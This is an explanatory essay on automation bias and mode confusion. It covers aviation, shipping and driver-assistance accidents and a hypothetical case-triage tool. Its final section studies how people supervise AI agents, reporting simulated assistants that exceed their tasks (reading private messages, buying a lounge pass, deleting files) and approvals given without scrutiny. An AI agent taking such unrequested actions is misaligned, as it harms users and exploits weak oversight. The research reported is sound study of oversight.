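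People can underuse advice and also check it too little. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A manager who saw only that staff often disagreed with the software might think they were checking it carefully when they were replacing its advice with their own hasty judgements.

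People's stated views of AI are also a poor guide to how they treat its mistakes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Silicon Canals describes one exercise, with 1,339 Greek teachers, in which the work deserved an eight and the score shown was five. Everything a teacher needed to spot the mistake was on the screen. Monash University's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they believed it came from an AI. Yet teachers say they distrust AI, as Dolan (2026) points out in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

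Since the work and the score were the same, the label must have caused the difference. The experiment is therefore evidence that the teachers deferred to the AI, even though they said they distrusted it. It doesn't show whether they failed to add up the marks or added them up and assumed the AI had a reason for its score, so we can't tell which remedy they needed.

People seem most likely to defer to a system when it recommends a specific answer, checking that answer takes effort, and they seldom learn of the system's mistakes. They seem most likely to overcorrect when they have seen it fail and feel sure of their own judgement, whether or not that confidence is justified. The same person can face both situations in one day. These are rough generalisations from very different tasks.

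If false alarms led staff at the small-claims service to dismiss one in ten of the 450 correct flags, they would overlook 45 urgent claims, almost as many as the 50 the software misses. A general warning to trust the software less could lead staff to dismiss more correct flags, and it would not help the 50 claimants the software missed unless somebody also opened some unflagged claims.

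## How people lose track of the active mode

In the experiments on wrong advice, the trouble began with a machine error. People also get into trouble when a machine works exactly as its designers intended but they are mistaken about which mode is active.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe mode errors as breakdowns between person and machine. These errors occur only when a user has lost track of the active mode and the machine responds differently to the same input in different modes. Even a machine with dozens of modes causes no mode errors if its user always knows which one is active.

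*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a remote control that works a television, a stereo, a cable box and a video recorder. Someone presses "VCR" to start a film, the phone rings, and they press "mute". Nothing happens, because the remote is still in video mode, where the mute button has no effect. The buttons spring back after use and there is no display, so users can only know the mode by remembering which mode button they pressed last. An office program whose "approve" button saves a letter in one mode and sends it in another would create a similar risk of error.

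In principle, a designer can prevent mode errors by making the active mode obvious or by giving each button only one effect. Both are harder when the machine can change mode by itself.

### Machines that change mode by themselves

Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something. Users typically gave a command that had a different effect in the current mode than they intended, and they usually noticed quickly. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods (1995) argue that more autonomous systems seem to have created new types of mode problem. An autopilot may change mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or to keep its speed within safe limits. A pilot can therefore be wrong about the mode without having touched anything, and the resulting error may be a failure to intervene.

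Their evidence comes mainly from the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. Pilots can type in a whole route and let the system fly it. They can also dial in a single target, such as an altitude or heading, and select a mode that flies the aircraft to it.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report a survey of 887 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 (15 per cent) replied. Of the 104 who had never flown a computerised cockpit before their current aircraft, 72 per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 54 per cent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Among the 19 who had flown one before, the figures were 42 and 11 per cent. Few pilots replied, and those who had been surprised had more reason to, so these percentages may be too high for pilots in general. However, an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots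 by Earl Wiener had similar results.

Twenty-eight of the pilots' reports of what had surprised them concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Most often, the pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that took the airspeed out of its target range, and the system switched to another mode to correct the speed, which could change that rate dramatically. Other pilots had programmed a descent but forgotten to select a lower altitude on a separate panel. The panel setting took priority, so the aircraft flew level past the point where the descent should have begun, and slowed down.

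Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had flown computerised cockpits for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each pilot flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor as co-pilot, and faced situations that the survey had suggested would be difficult. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most did badly when something unusual happened.

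Before take-off, for example, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back below 64 knots without disconnecting the automatic throttle, it pushes them forward again towards take-off power. Above that speed, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, although three of them realised their mistake when asked about it. The other four gave the right answer at once, but one of them thought disconnecting it was just standard procedure and did not know the reason.

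The researchers also asked how pilots would leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio signals. A pilot might need to do this quickly to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots knew no way of doing it, and only three knew all three ways. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work.

These results show that experienced pilots can have serious gaps in their knowledge of the modes. They don't show how often pilots mistake the active mode on an ordinary flight, because Sarter and Woods chose situations they expected to be difficult, and many of their questions tested what pilots knew about modes in general. The pilots also only described how they would abandon the take-off. Two who were unsure said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case, which might have worked.

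Experience helped pilots avoid some mode errors. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode that would act on a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But five of the experienced pilots and three of the trainees selected the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

Sarter and Woods suggest three reasons why 1,000 hours in the cockpit left such gaps: pilots get by with a few familiar modes, situations that would expose a misunderstanding are rare, and the displays do little to correct one. A pilot can therefore fly for years without discovering the gap. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. If such unawareness is common, surveys will understate the problem, since people can't report gaps they don't know about.

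### Design features that cause confusion

The number of modes matters because users have to learn what each one does and how it interacts with the others. Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) say a typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical movement. Several are active at once, so a pilot has to keep track of a combination. The 737-300's system offers at least five ways to change altitude. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught only a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job.

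An indirect mode change is one that the system makes because of its own logic or sensed conditions, without an immediate instruction from the user. Rosenkrans describes a 2007 incident in which a Boeing 737 flew into another aircraft's turbulent wake while turning towards an assigned heading. The autopilot switched out of the mode that would have stopped the turn at that heading. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

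Weak feedback makes indirect changes much more dangerous. On the displays the Boeing researchers studied, a green box briefly appears around a mode indication when it changes, but the researchers found that pilots still missed 30 to 40 per cent of the changes. In a 1995 simulator experiment, researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path, although the display showed every change normally.

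Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover a mode problem from how the aircraft moves, such as when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. This may leave too little time to recover. They distinguish between having data on a display and being able to understand it with little mental effort. Disappearing information is especially easy to miss. When Sarter and Woods simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, the relevant symbols vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, and some pilots took several minutes to realise anything was wrong.

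The fourth feature is a control whose effect depends on the active mode. On one airliner, selecting a lower altitude normally changed only the target altitude. But if the aircraft was already levelling off near its previous target, the same action started a descent with the engines at idle and cancelled any altitude limits the pilot had programmed. This contributed to a fatal crash at Bangalore in 1990. Displays can have a similar problem. In another cockpit, pilots used the same window to enter either a descent rate or a descent angle, depending on the mode, so 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees.

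Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its user has an incomplete idea of how it works, and its feedback is weak. This is plausible, but the surveys, incident reports and simulator studies behind it did not vary each factor separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

US guidance from 2006 recommends that displays box and flash important mode changes for about ten seconds. This might help, although pilots missed many changes that were already marked with a brief green box. Boeing designers have proposed something more radical, a system with only seven modes. Sarter and Woods also favour fewer and simpler modes, but they note that customers with different needs push manufacturers to add more.

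### Comparing the machine with the user's idea of it

Engineers can look for confusing modes before anyone uses the machine. The formal method has four steps:

1. List the states the machine can be in, and the state that follows from each action or event. Include changes that happen without any action by the user.
2. Describe what the user believes about the machine in the same way, as states and transitions. This description is usually simpler.
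3. Start the two descriptions in matching states and apply the same sequence of actions and events to both.
4. Look for a point where the user's description predicts something different from what the machine does, or where one action can have two outcomes and the user has no way to tell which to expect.

The last possibility can be written more precisely. Suppose m₁ and m₂ are two states of the machine and a is an action. The design invites mode confusion if

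display(m₁) = display(m₂) but outcome(m₁, a) ≠ outcome(m₂, a)

where "display" covers everything the user can currently observe, and the outcomes differ in a way that matters to the user.

On a rainy night, Asaf Degani set his cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow motorway traffic. When the rain stopped, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and by then he had forgotten about the cruise control. At his exit, he took his foot off the accelerator to slow down on the ramp, which ended in a curve into a busy junction. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car surged forward. He lost control as it sped into the junction, which was luckily empty.

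Andre and Degani describe the car and driver as having five possible states:

| Level | Cruise control | Who controls the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Driver |
| 2 | On, with no speed stored | Driver |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored, after the driver has braked | Driver |
| 4 | On and engaged, with a speed stored | Driver, by pressing the accelerator |
| 5 | On, engaged and active | Machine |

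Pressing the "set speed" button at level two takes the car to level five. Pressing the accelerator then takes it to level four, and pressing the brake takes it to level three. The only automatic change is from level four back to level five, which happens when the driver has released the accelerator and the car has slowed to the stored speed.

When the driver released the accelerator, the car kept slowing down at level two, but at level four it slowed to 40 and the cruise control held it there. The car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged, and its switches looked the same at both levels. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not tell from the controls what releasing the accelerator would do.

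A driver with a good memory could tell which mode is active, but Andre and Degani deliberately exclude memory and require the display alone to be enough. That seems reasonable for a setting the driver may have chosen ten miles ago, though the standard is demanding. Many harmless gadgets would fail it, so a designer also has to consider how bad an unexpected outcome would be.

One remedy the diagram suggests is a light that comes on only when the cruise control is engaged, which would distinguish level four from level two. A driver could also tap the brake before the ramp, because the car would then keep slowing down from either level. But only a driver who suspected that the cruise control might be engaged would think of doing this, and Degani did not suspect it.

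### What automated checking adds

An engineer can check five states by hand, but real systems have far too many to check that way. In model checking, a program explores every state the machine could reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a rule. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied this method to a surprise that a crew encountered in a NASA simulator study of an MD-88 airliner.

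Air traffic control had told the crew to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain armed the "capture" function, which should have made the aircraft level off at that height. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture function, which had already triggered. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. Earlier in the flight, this would only have changed how fast the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, but now it cancelled the levelling-off, and nothing remained to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft eventually levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

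Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, one for its vertical mode and one for whether capture was armed. He described a pilot's likely belief with a third. This imaginary pilot thinks that capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the target or the pilot switches it off. The rule was that the pilot should expect the aircraft to stop at the target exactly when the autopilot was either armed to capture it or already levelling off. Three events are enough to break this rule:

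| Event | Vertical mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects to stop at target? | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears target | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts climb | Climb | No | Yes | No |

In Rushby's model, the vertical mode has four possible values and the other variables have two each, so there are at most 16 combinations. Engineers routinely use the same program on computer hardware designs with tens of millions of reachable states.

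Simulator tests cover only a small fraction of what a crew and an autopilot could do together, and a test pilot might never adjust the climb at the critical moment. A model checker tries every order of events that its model allows, and it can be used early, when the design is still cheap to change.

Rushby already knew about the surprise he was looking for, so his example shows only that the method can reproduce a known problem. Better evidence that it can find new ones comes from a team at NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins, who analysed a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. Rosenkrans reports that their formal analysis found hidden modes, pilot inputs that had no effect, and surprising ways in and out of unusual modes. Pilots might never encounter some of these in practice.

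The main difficulty is describing what the user believes. Analysts can't observe a pilot's beliefs directly, so they have to infer them from training materials or expert advice. Rushby thinks this is good enough, because the aim is to find designs that conflict with a reasonable person's expectations rather than to describe a particular person. This defence works well when the program finds a conflict, because people can then judge whether the belief behind it is plausible.

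The method works less well when the program finds no conflict. If an analyst adds to the imaginary pilot's beliefs that adjusting the climb during levelling-off cancels the capture, the conflict in the table disappears. But the autopilot is the same, and a real pilot who doesn't know this could still fly through 5,000 feet. Even a pilot who knows it might not think of it in time. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, three pilots knew about the automatic throttle but left it out of their answer until someone asked. An analyst who relied on what pilots can recite in an exam would therefore make the imaginary pilot too knowledgeable.

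The description of the machine may also be wrong. Rushby said he had no idea whether his description matched the real autopilot, because he only wanted to explain the method. Engineers often simplify a model by leaving out physical constraints. This can cause false alarms because the model then allows impossible events, such as an aircraft reaching an altitude before it gets near it. If the simplified model never breaks the rule, adding the constraints won't make it do so. But the check can still miss faults if the model omits something the real machine can do, and Rushby presents his method as a way to find faults rather than prove there are none.

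Later researchers have tried to make the analysis more realistic. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) adds separate descriptions of the operator's goals and tasks and of the environment. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulations of pilots and automation over time.

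A basic check of this kind also does not measure how likely a confusing sequence is, or whether a person will notice the display meant to prevent confusion. With an "engaged" light, Degani's car would have passed the display test at levels two and four, but someone would have to watch people drive to find out whether they would look at the light before they reached the ramp.

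## What accidents in the air, at sea and on the road show

Accident investigators start from the harm and work backwards, unlike engineers who check a design in advance. They use recorders, wreckage and interviews to establish what the machine did, what the people in charge of it believed, and what feedback could have corrected them.

### Three crews who misjudged their automation

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

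About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, and ignores wind and current (NTSB, 1997). Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect this change, so it went on steering by the receiver's positions. The ship grounded about a day and a half later, which means the error grew by roughly half a mile an hour, probably too slowly for any one position to have looked odd beside the one before.

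The officers believed they were following satellite positions and had stopped checking them against other sources. Most of the feedback available to them was weak. The receiver could show "SOL" when it had no valid satellite position, as the NTSB (1995) noted in an earlier letter. The autopilot also had an alarm for disagreements of more than 200 metres between position estimates, but it was little use once both estimates relied on the same speed and heading. The best check was a separate radio navigation receiver, Loran-C, whose data confirmed the ship's true position after the grounding. The second officer had also let at least one earlier warning pass when, shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead". He acknowledged the report but took no action, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*.

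The crew of Asiana flight 214 had only seconds to react when their Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. It struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB investigated the accident in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). Earlier in the approach, the aircraft had started to climb unexpectedly, and the pilot flying had pulled the thrust levers back to idle to stop it. This put the automatic throttle into "hold" mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and no longer controls speed. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that hold mode exists for convenience, because pilots of older models had to disengage the automatic throttle to make a temporary adjustment.

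GBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014) reports that, according to the airline, the crew reasonably believed the automatic throttle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land. It nearly did so by chance. With the autopilot off, the throttle would have returned to controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same moment. Slides by the NTSB show that the two were never off together, and that the aircraft's manuals did not mention the informal practice of switching them off and on again.

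The airspeed indicator gave the crew better feedback than the mode display, because pilots can interpret a falling speed without any knowledge of modes. At about 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute with its engines idling, and neither pilot made the call-out due at that height. The pilot monitoring said "speed" at 90 feet, which would have been about 20 seconds later at that rate of descent. Mode confusion explains why the speed fell, but not why two pilots let it keep falling. The NTSB included both problems in its probable cause, along with poor management of the descent and a late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the automation's complexity and poor documentation as contributing factors.

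In the third case the pilots intervened actively. On 11 February 1991 an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was landing automatically at Moscow when controllers told the crew to abandon the approach. The crew reprogrammed the autopilot to do so but then resisted its actions, according to Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database. The captain moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, while the autopilot tilted the tailplane itself the opposite way. The aircraft stalled and the crew temporarily lost control, but all 109 people on board were unhurt, according to Wikipedia's *1991 Interflug A310 incident*.

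The captain's beliefs are harder to establish here than in the other two cases. He presumably expected the aircraft to respond to the control column, as a car on cruise control responds to the brake. The feedback was also misleading, as a later and much worse accident shows. In 1994 the first officer of an Airbus A300-600R engaged the autopilot in go-around mode while he was trying to descend. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, he pushed the column further forward as the autopilot moved the tailplane to its nose-up limit, and his own pushing masked the growing imbalance.

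Complacency explains much of what happened on the Royal Majesty, because a single comparison with Loran-C might have exposed the error, but it explains almost nothing about the Interflug incident. Closer attention there would have helped only if it had led the captain to disconnect the autopilot.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Investigators usually cannot tell whether someone failed to see a hazard or saw it and relied on the machine. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) separated these possibilities in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, whose cars had highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road.

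The researchers reminded drivers to supervise the car and explicitly told them about its limitations and their own responsibility. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the object. With so few drivers, the true share could plausibly be from about 19 to 39 per cent. The researchers think these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

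Some drivers may also have thought that a garbage bag wasn't worth braking for, or that nobody would let them get hurt on a test track. But the experiment is good evidence that people can look directly at the relevant information and still rely on the machine to act on it. The attentional account of automation bias explains such errors less well than those people make when they have not looked.

### Fatal crashes in hands-free cars

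The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) contains the most detailed official findings on partly automated driving. It covers two crashes in 2024 in which Mustang Mach-E cars using Ford's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. BlueCruise steers and controls speed, and on certain highways the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road.

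In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 74.7 miles per hour hit a Honda stopped in its lane at night. Above 65 miles per hour, the Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design because sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden braking is also dangerous. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this behaviour. Automatic emergency braking was on but did not activate. In *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores (2026) quotes a Ford statement pointing out that the investigators had found no equipment failures in BlueCruise, the company's driver-assistance system.

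A camera-based system monitored the driver's gaze and issued an alert if he looked away from the road for five seconds straight. In the five seconds before impact, he looked at the road for one second, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and at the navigation screen the rest of the time. Each glance restarted the timer, so the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, until impact.

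Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has a stricter test. It expects a warning once a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system that met this standard would probably have warned him. But he had already received two alerts in that time, the later one 8 seconds before the crash, so another might not have saved the Honda's driver.

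The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was driving at about 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour zone, and was probably using her phone. When investigators put another driver in her position, holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the camera system recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation led to the distraction in both crashes. This is an inference, because gaze data show where a driver looked but not why, and people also look at screens and phones in ordinary cars. Road studies cited in the report give it some support, since drivers did more unrelated things and looked away for longer when partial automation was on.

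A crash in a car with a driver-assistance system is not always caused by trusting the system. More recently, in September 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation into comma.ai's driver-assistance system, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). In July, by contrast, the NTSB said that a Tesla driver had overridden the car's automation before a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

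### Why accidents cannot give rates

Calculating an accident rate requires the number of accidents and the number of opportunities for them, such as miles driven with the automation on. Investigation reports describe a few accidents in great detail but don't cover the voyages, flights and drives on which people behaved the same way and arrived safely.

Even the count of accidents can be badly incomplete. Manufacturers must tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving partial automation. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 of these crashes, about 85 per cent of the total, while nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. The NTSB thinks much of this gap comes from differences in how manufacturers find out about crashes. Tesla's cars usually notify the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an internet forum.

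The small-claims service would have a similar problem if it investigated only its failures. Suppose staff never open unflagged claims. An investigator who looked into the 50 urgent claims among them would find each time that nobody had opened the file, and might conclude that this was careless. But nobody opened the 9,025 non-urgent files either, and that did no harm. The investigator would learn how urgent claims get missed, which is useful, but not whether opening unflagged files is worth the effort.

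Comparisons between groups are better for that purpose. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. Partial automation did not lower crash rates. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better or worse.

### What aviation changed

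Airlines now guard against these failures in several ways. Cockpit displays mark mode changes. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and they call out modes, heights and deviations so that each knows what the other has seen. Pilots also practise flying by hand. After the Asiana accident, the NTSB (2014) asked the airline to reinforce its procedures for operating the automation and making the related call-outs, and to let its pilots fly manually more often.

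The evidence that these measures work is mostly indirect. Flying has become much safer since the 1990s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period, so it is hard to credit any one of them. Clear marking of mode changes isn't enough, since pilots still miss many of the marked changes. Call-outs can help only if crews make them, and the Asiana crew left out the one at 500 feet. The nearest evidence on manual practice is the gauge-watching experiment, in which people only partly recovered once the software was off.

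A second check is valuable when it is independent of the first. If two people each catch 80 per cent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If both rely on the same faulty source, the second person may add nothing. The Royal Majesty had several people on watch, but a second officer who consulted the same GPS positions would have confirmed the wrong position. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second student made no significant difference either.

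The NTSB doubts that warnings and instructions help drivers much, and prefers designs that keep them involved. It cites research in which drivers paid more attention when the car shared the steering with them, and so kept less precisely to the centre of the lane. This fits the finding that people monitor software more closely when its reliability varies. It also poses a problem for manufacturers, because people may supervise a smoother product less well.

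### From the cockpit to the case file

The lesson that applies most directly to casework is the value of an independent source. Two clerks who read the triage system's summary of a claim are like two officers reading the same GPS receiver, and if the summary leaves out a deadline, both will miss it. A clerk who opens the claimant's letter has an independent check, as Loran-C was for the officers. The driving evidence also suggests treating records of attention with caution. A log can prove that a clerk had a file open for 40 seconds, but not that the clerk assessed it properly. The San Antonio driver's glances also counted as attention, and the drivers on the test track really were looking.

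Other lessons carry over less well. Most clerks do not need to retake control within 20 seconds and can stop to ask someone, so practising rapid takeovers would help them little. Call-outs require a second person to listen, but case reviewers often work alone. A manager could assign a second reviewer but would have to pay for the extra person, whereas an airliner's crew already includes one on every flight.

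Aviation and casework differ most in what people learn from their mistakes. A pilot who has misunderstood a mode often finds out within minutes, because the aircraft flies through its target altitude or slows down. Even so, experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's study had serious gaps in their knowledge. A clerk who passes over an urgent claim usually sees nothing happen. The claimant misses the time limit weeks later, and may blame herself or give up without learning that software sorted her claim. No recorder preserves what the clerk saw, and nobody investigates. A casework service with no reported accidents may therefore be safe, or it may have no way of finding out about the accidents it has had.

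## How modes and defaults mislead people who handle cases

Case software has modes, as an autopilot does. A claim usually stays undecided while an officer leaves it alone, but in some modes the software issues a ruling if the officer does not act. An officer who is wrong about which mode is active can therefore let a ruling go out unintentionally.

### Settings that act as modes

At least five settings in case software can act as modes:

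- Who acts: the software may recommend an outcome, write a ruling for an officer to send, or send the ruling itself.
- What approval causes: clicking "approve" may save a note, send a letter or close the case.
- What silence causes: an untouched case may wait, move to a colleague or become a decision. This is the default outcome.
- Which threshold applies: a claim may need to look slightly urgent or very urgent before the software flags it.
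- Which model version is running: an update may change the kinds of mistake the software makes.

Changes to a threshold or model version are easy to overlook because every button works as it did before, but they alter how much an officer can infer from the absence of a flag. At the small-claims service, about one unflagged claim in 180 is urgent. Suppose a manager raises the threshold to save staff time, and the software now flags only 350 of the 500 urgent claims, along with 250 others. About one unflagged claim in 63 is then urgent. If missing an urgent claim costs the claimant £1,000, the expected benefit of opening an unflagged claim rises from about £4.40 to nearly £13, for £5 of staff time. An officer who had sensibly stopped opening unflagged claims would see no sign that this had become a mistake. A supplier's update could have the same effect without anyone at the service choosing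 it.

Suppliers sometimes change defaults. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands and edit files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default in which the tool asked for approval before doing either. Users could instead confine it to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, or turn off all the approval requests. Anthropic then added "auto mode", which it presents as a safer way to skip the requests, and later made it the default on several subscription plans. Anthropic announced the change publicly and explained how to choose a different default, but someone who missed the announcement might still expect the tool to ask.

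### A claim decided over a weekend

Suppose the small-claims service adds a tool that can draft rulings, with three modes:

| Mode | Who writes the ruling | Effect of "approve" | Effect of doing nothing | Automatic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Officer | Saves the software's recommendation to the file | Claim waits | None |
| Draft | Software | Sends the ruling | Claim waits | To auto-issue, if more than 200 drafts are waiting at 5 pm |
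| Auto-issue | Software | Sends the ruling | Software sends the ruling after 48 hours | Back to draft, once 200 or fewer are waiting |

For drafts that are already waiting when the software enters auto-issue mode, the 48 hours start at the switch.

The service receives 10,000 claims a year, or about 40 per working day, and five officers each decide eight a day. One week, two officers are away and the other three decide 24 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 16 a day, from 130 on Monday morning to 210 on Friday evening.

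At 4.30 pm on Friday, an officer opens a draft that rejects a claim for a £600 deposit. She suspects the software has ignored a photograph the claimant attached, and decides to ask a colleague on Monday. Her screen shows "draft". At 5 pm the software counts 210 drafts and switches to auto-issue. At 5 pm on Sunday it sends all 210 rulings, including hers. The backlog is now almost empty, so the software returns to draft mode, and on Monday morning her screen shows "draft", as it did on Friday.

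The officer was right to doubt the draft, but it went out because her doubt kept her from responding before the time limit. The result would have been the same if she had quickly approved it without looking carefully at the photograph. When a system sends a draft unless someone responds in time, officials can't freely set a file aside while they ask someone about it.

She would also have had trouble discovering the difference between the two modes through ordinary use, since "approve" does the same thing in both and only taking no action has a different effect. Even an engineer who compared the software's states with the officer's beliefs would find no conflict unless the list of events included 48 hours passing with no action.

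The automatic switch makes matters worse because it happens when staff are furthest behind. Even if all three officers had known about it and the 48 hours had been two full working days, they could have decided only 48 of the 210 claims. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) say that people need both the ability and the time to intervene, and that overloaded people will otherwise be held responsible for automated actions they could not have controlled. If officers normally change one draft in ten, they would have changed about 21 of the 210 rulings.

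### What people check when they supervise AI agents

Researchers have rarely measured mode confusion in casework directly, so it is hard to say how often officers make this kind of mistake. Much of the argument relies on analogies with cockpits and, more recently, with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as editing files or making purchases. Supervising an agent resembles casework in that a person reads a proposed action on a screen and approves or rejects it. But most of the research on agents concerns programmers, who usually choose their own settings and can often undo a mistake, while an officer may be able to do neither. On the other hand, a programmer supervising an agent can have many more permissions to keep track of than an officer using a drafting tool with three modes.

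Many supervisors admit approving requests without reading them properly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skimmed them, and 21 per cent that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be worse.

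According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of the tool's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so, as with the Durham police, frequent agreement doesn't prove carelessness. It does mean that a reviewer rarely has a reason to say no, like someone searching for a rare target.

Reading a request carefully may not help if the request doesn't describe what approval will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was involved in 80 of these and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. An "approve" button that sends a ruling to both parties has the same fault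 if its label doesn't mention this.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people would stop an agent from exceeding its task. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second made this decision only for actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven that went beyond the tasks. A third first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

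When asked about an unrequested action, the three groups approved it 40, 46 and 67 per cent of the time, but all three reported feeling highly in control. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then said yes so often that people had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the tasks did not require but many travellers would welcome. No real money or messages were involved. But more than a third of the participants who were asked let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Requiring a person's approval evidently doesn't guarantee much scrutiny. People who had to approve everything spent an average of 142 seconds in total on the 18 actions, or about eight seconds per action.

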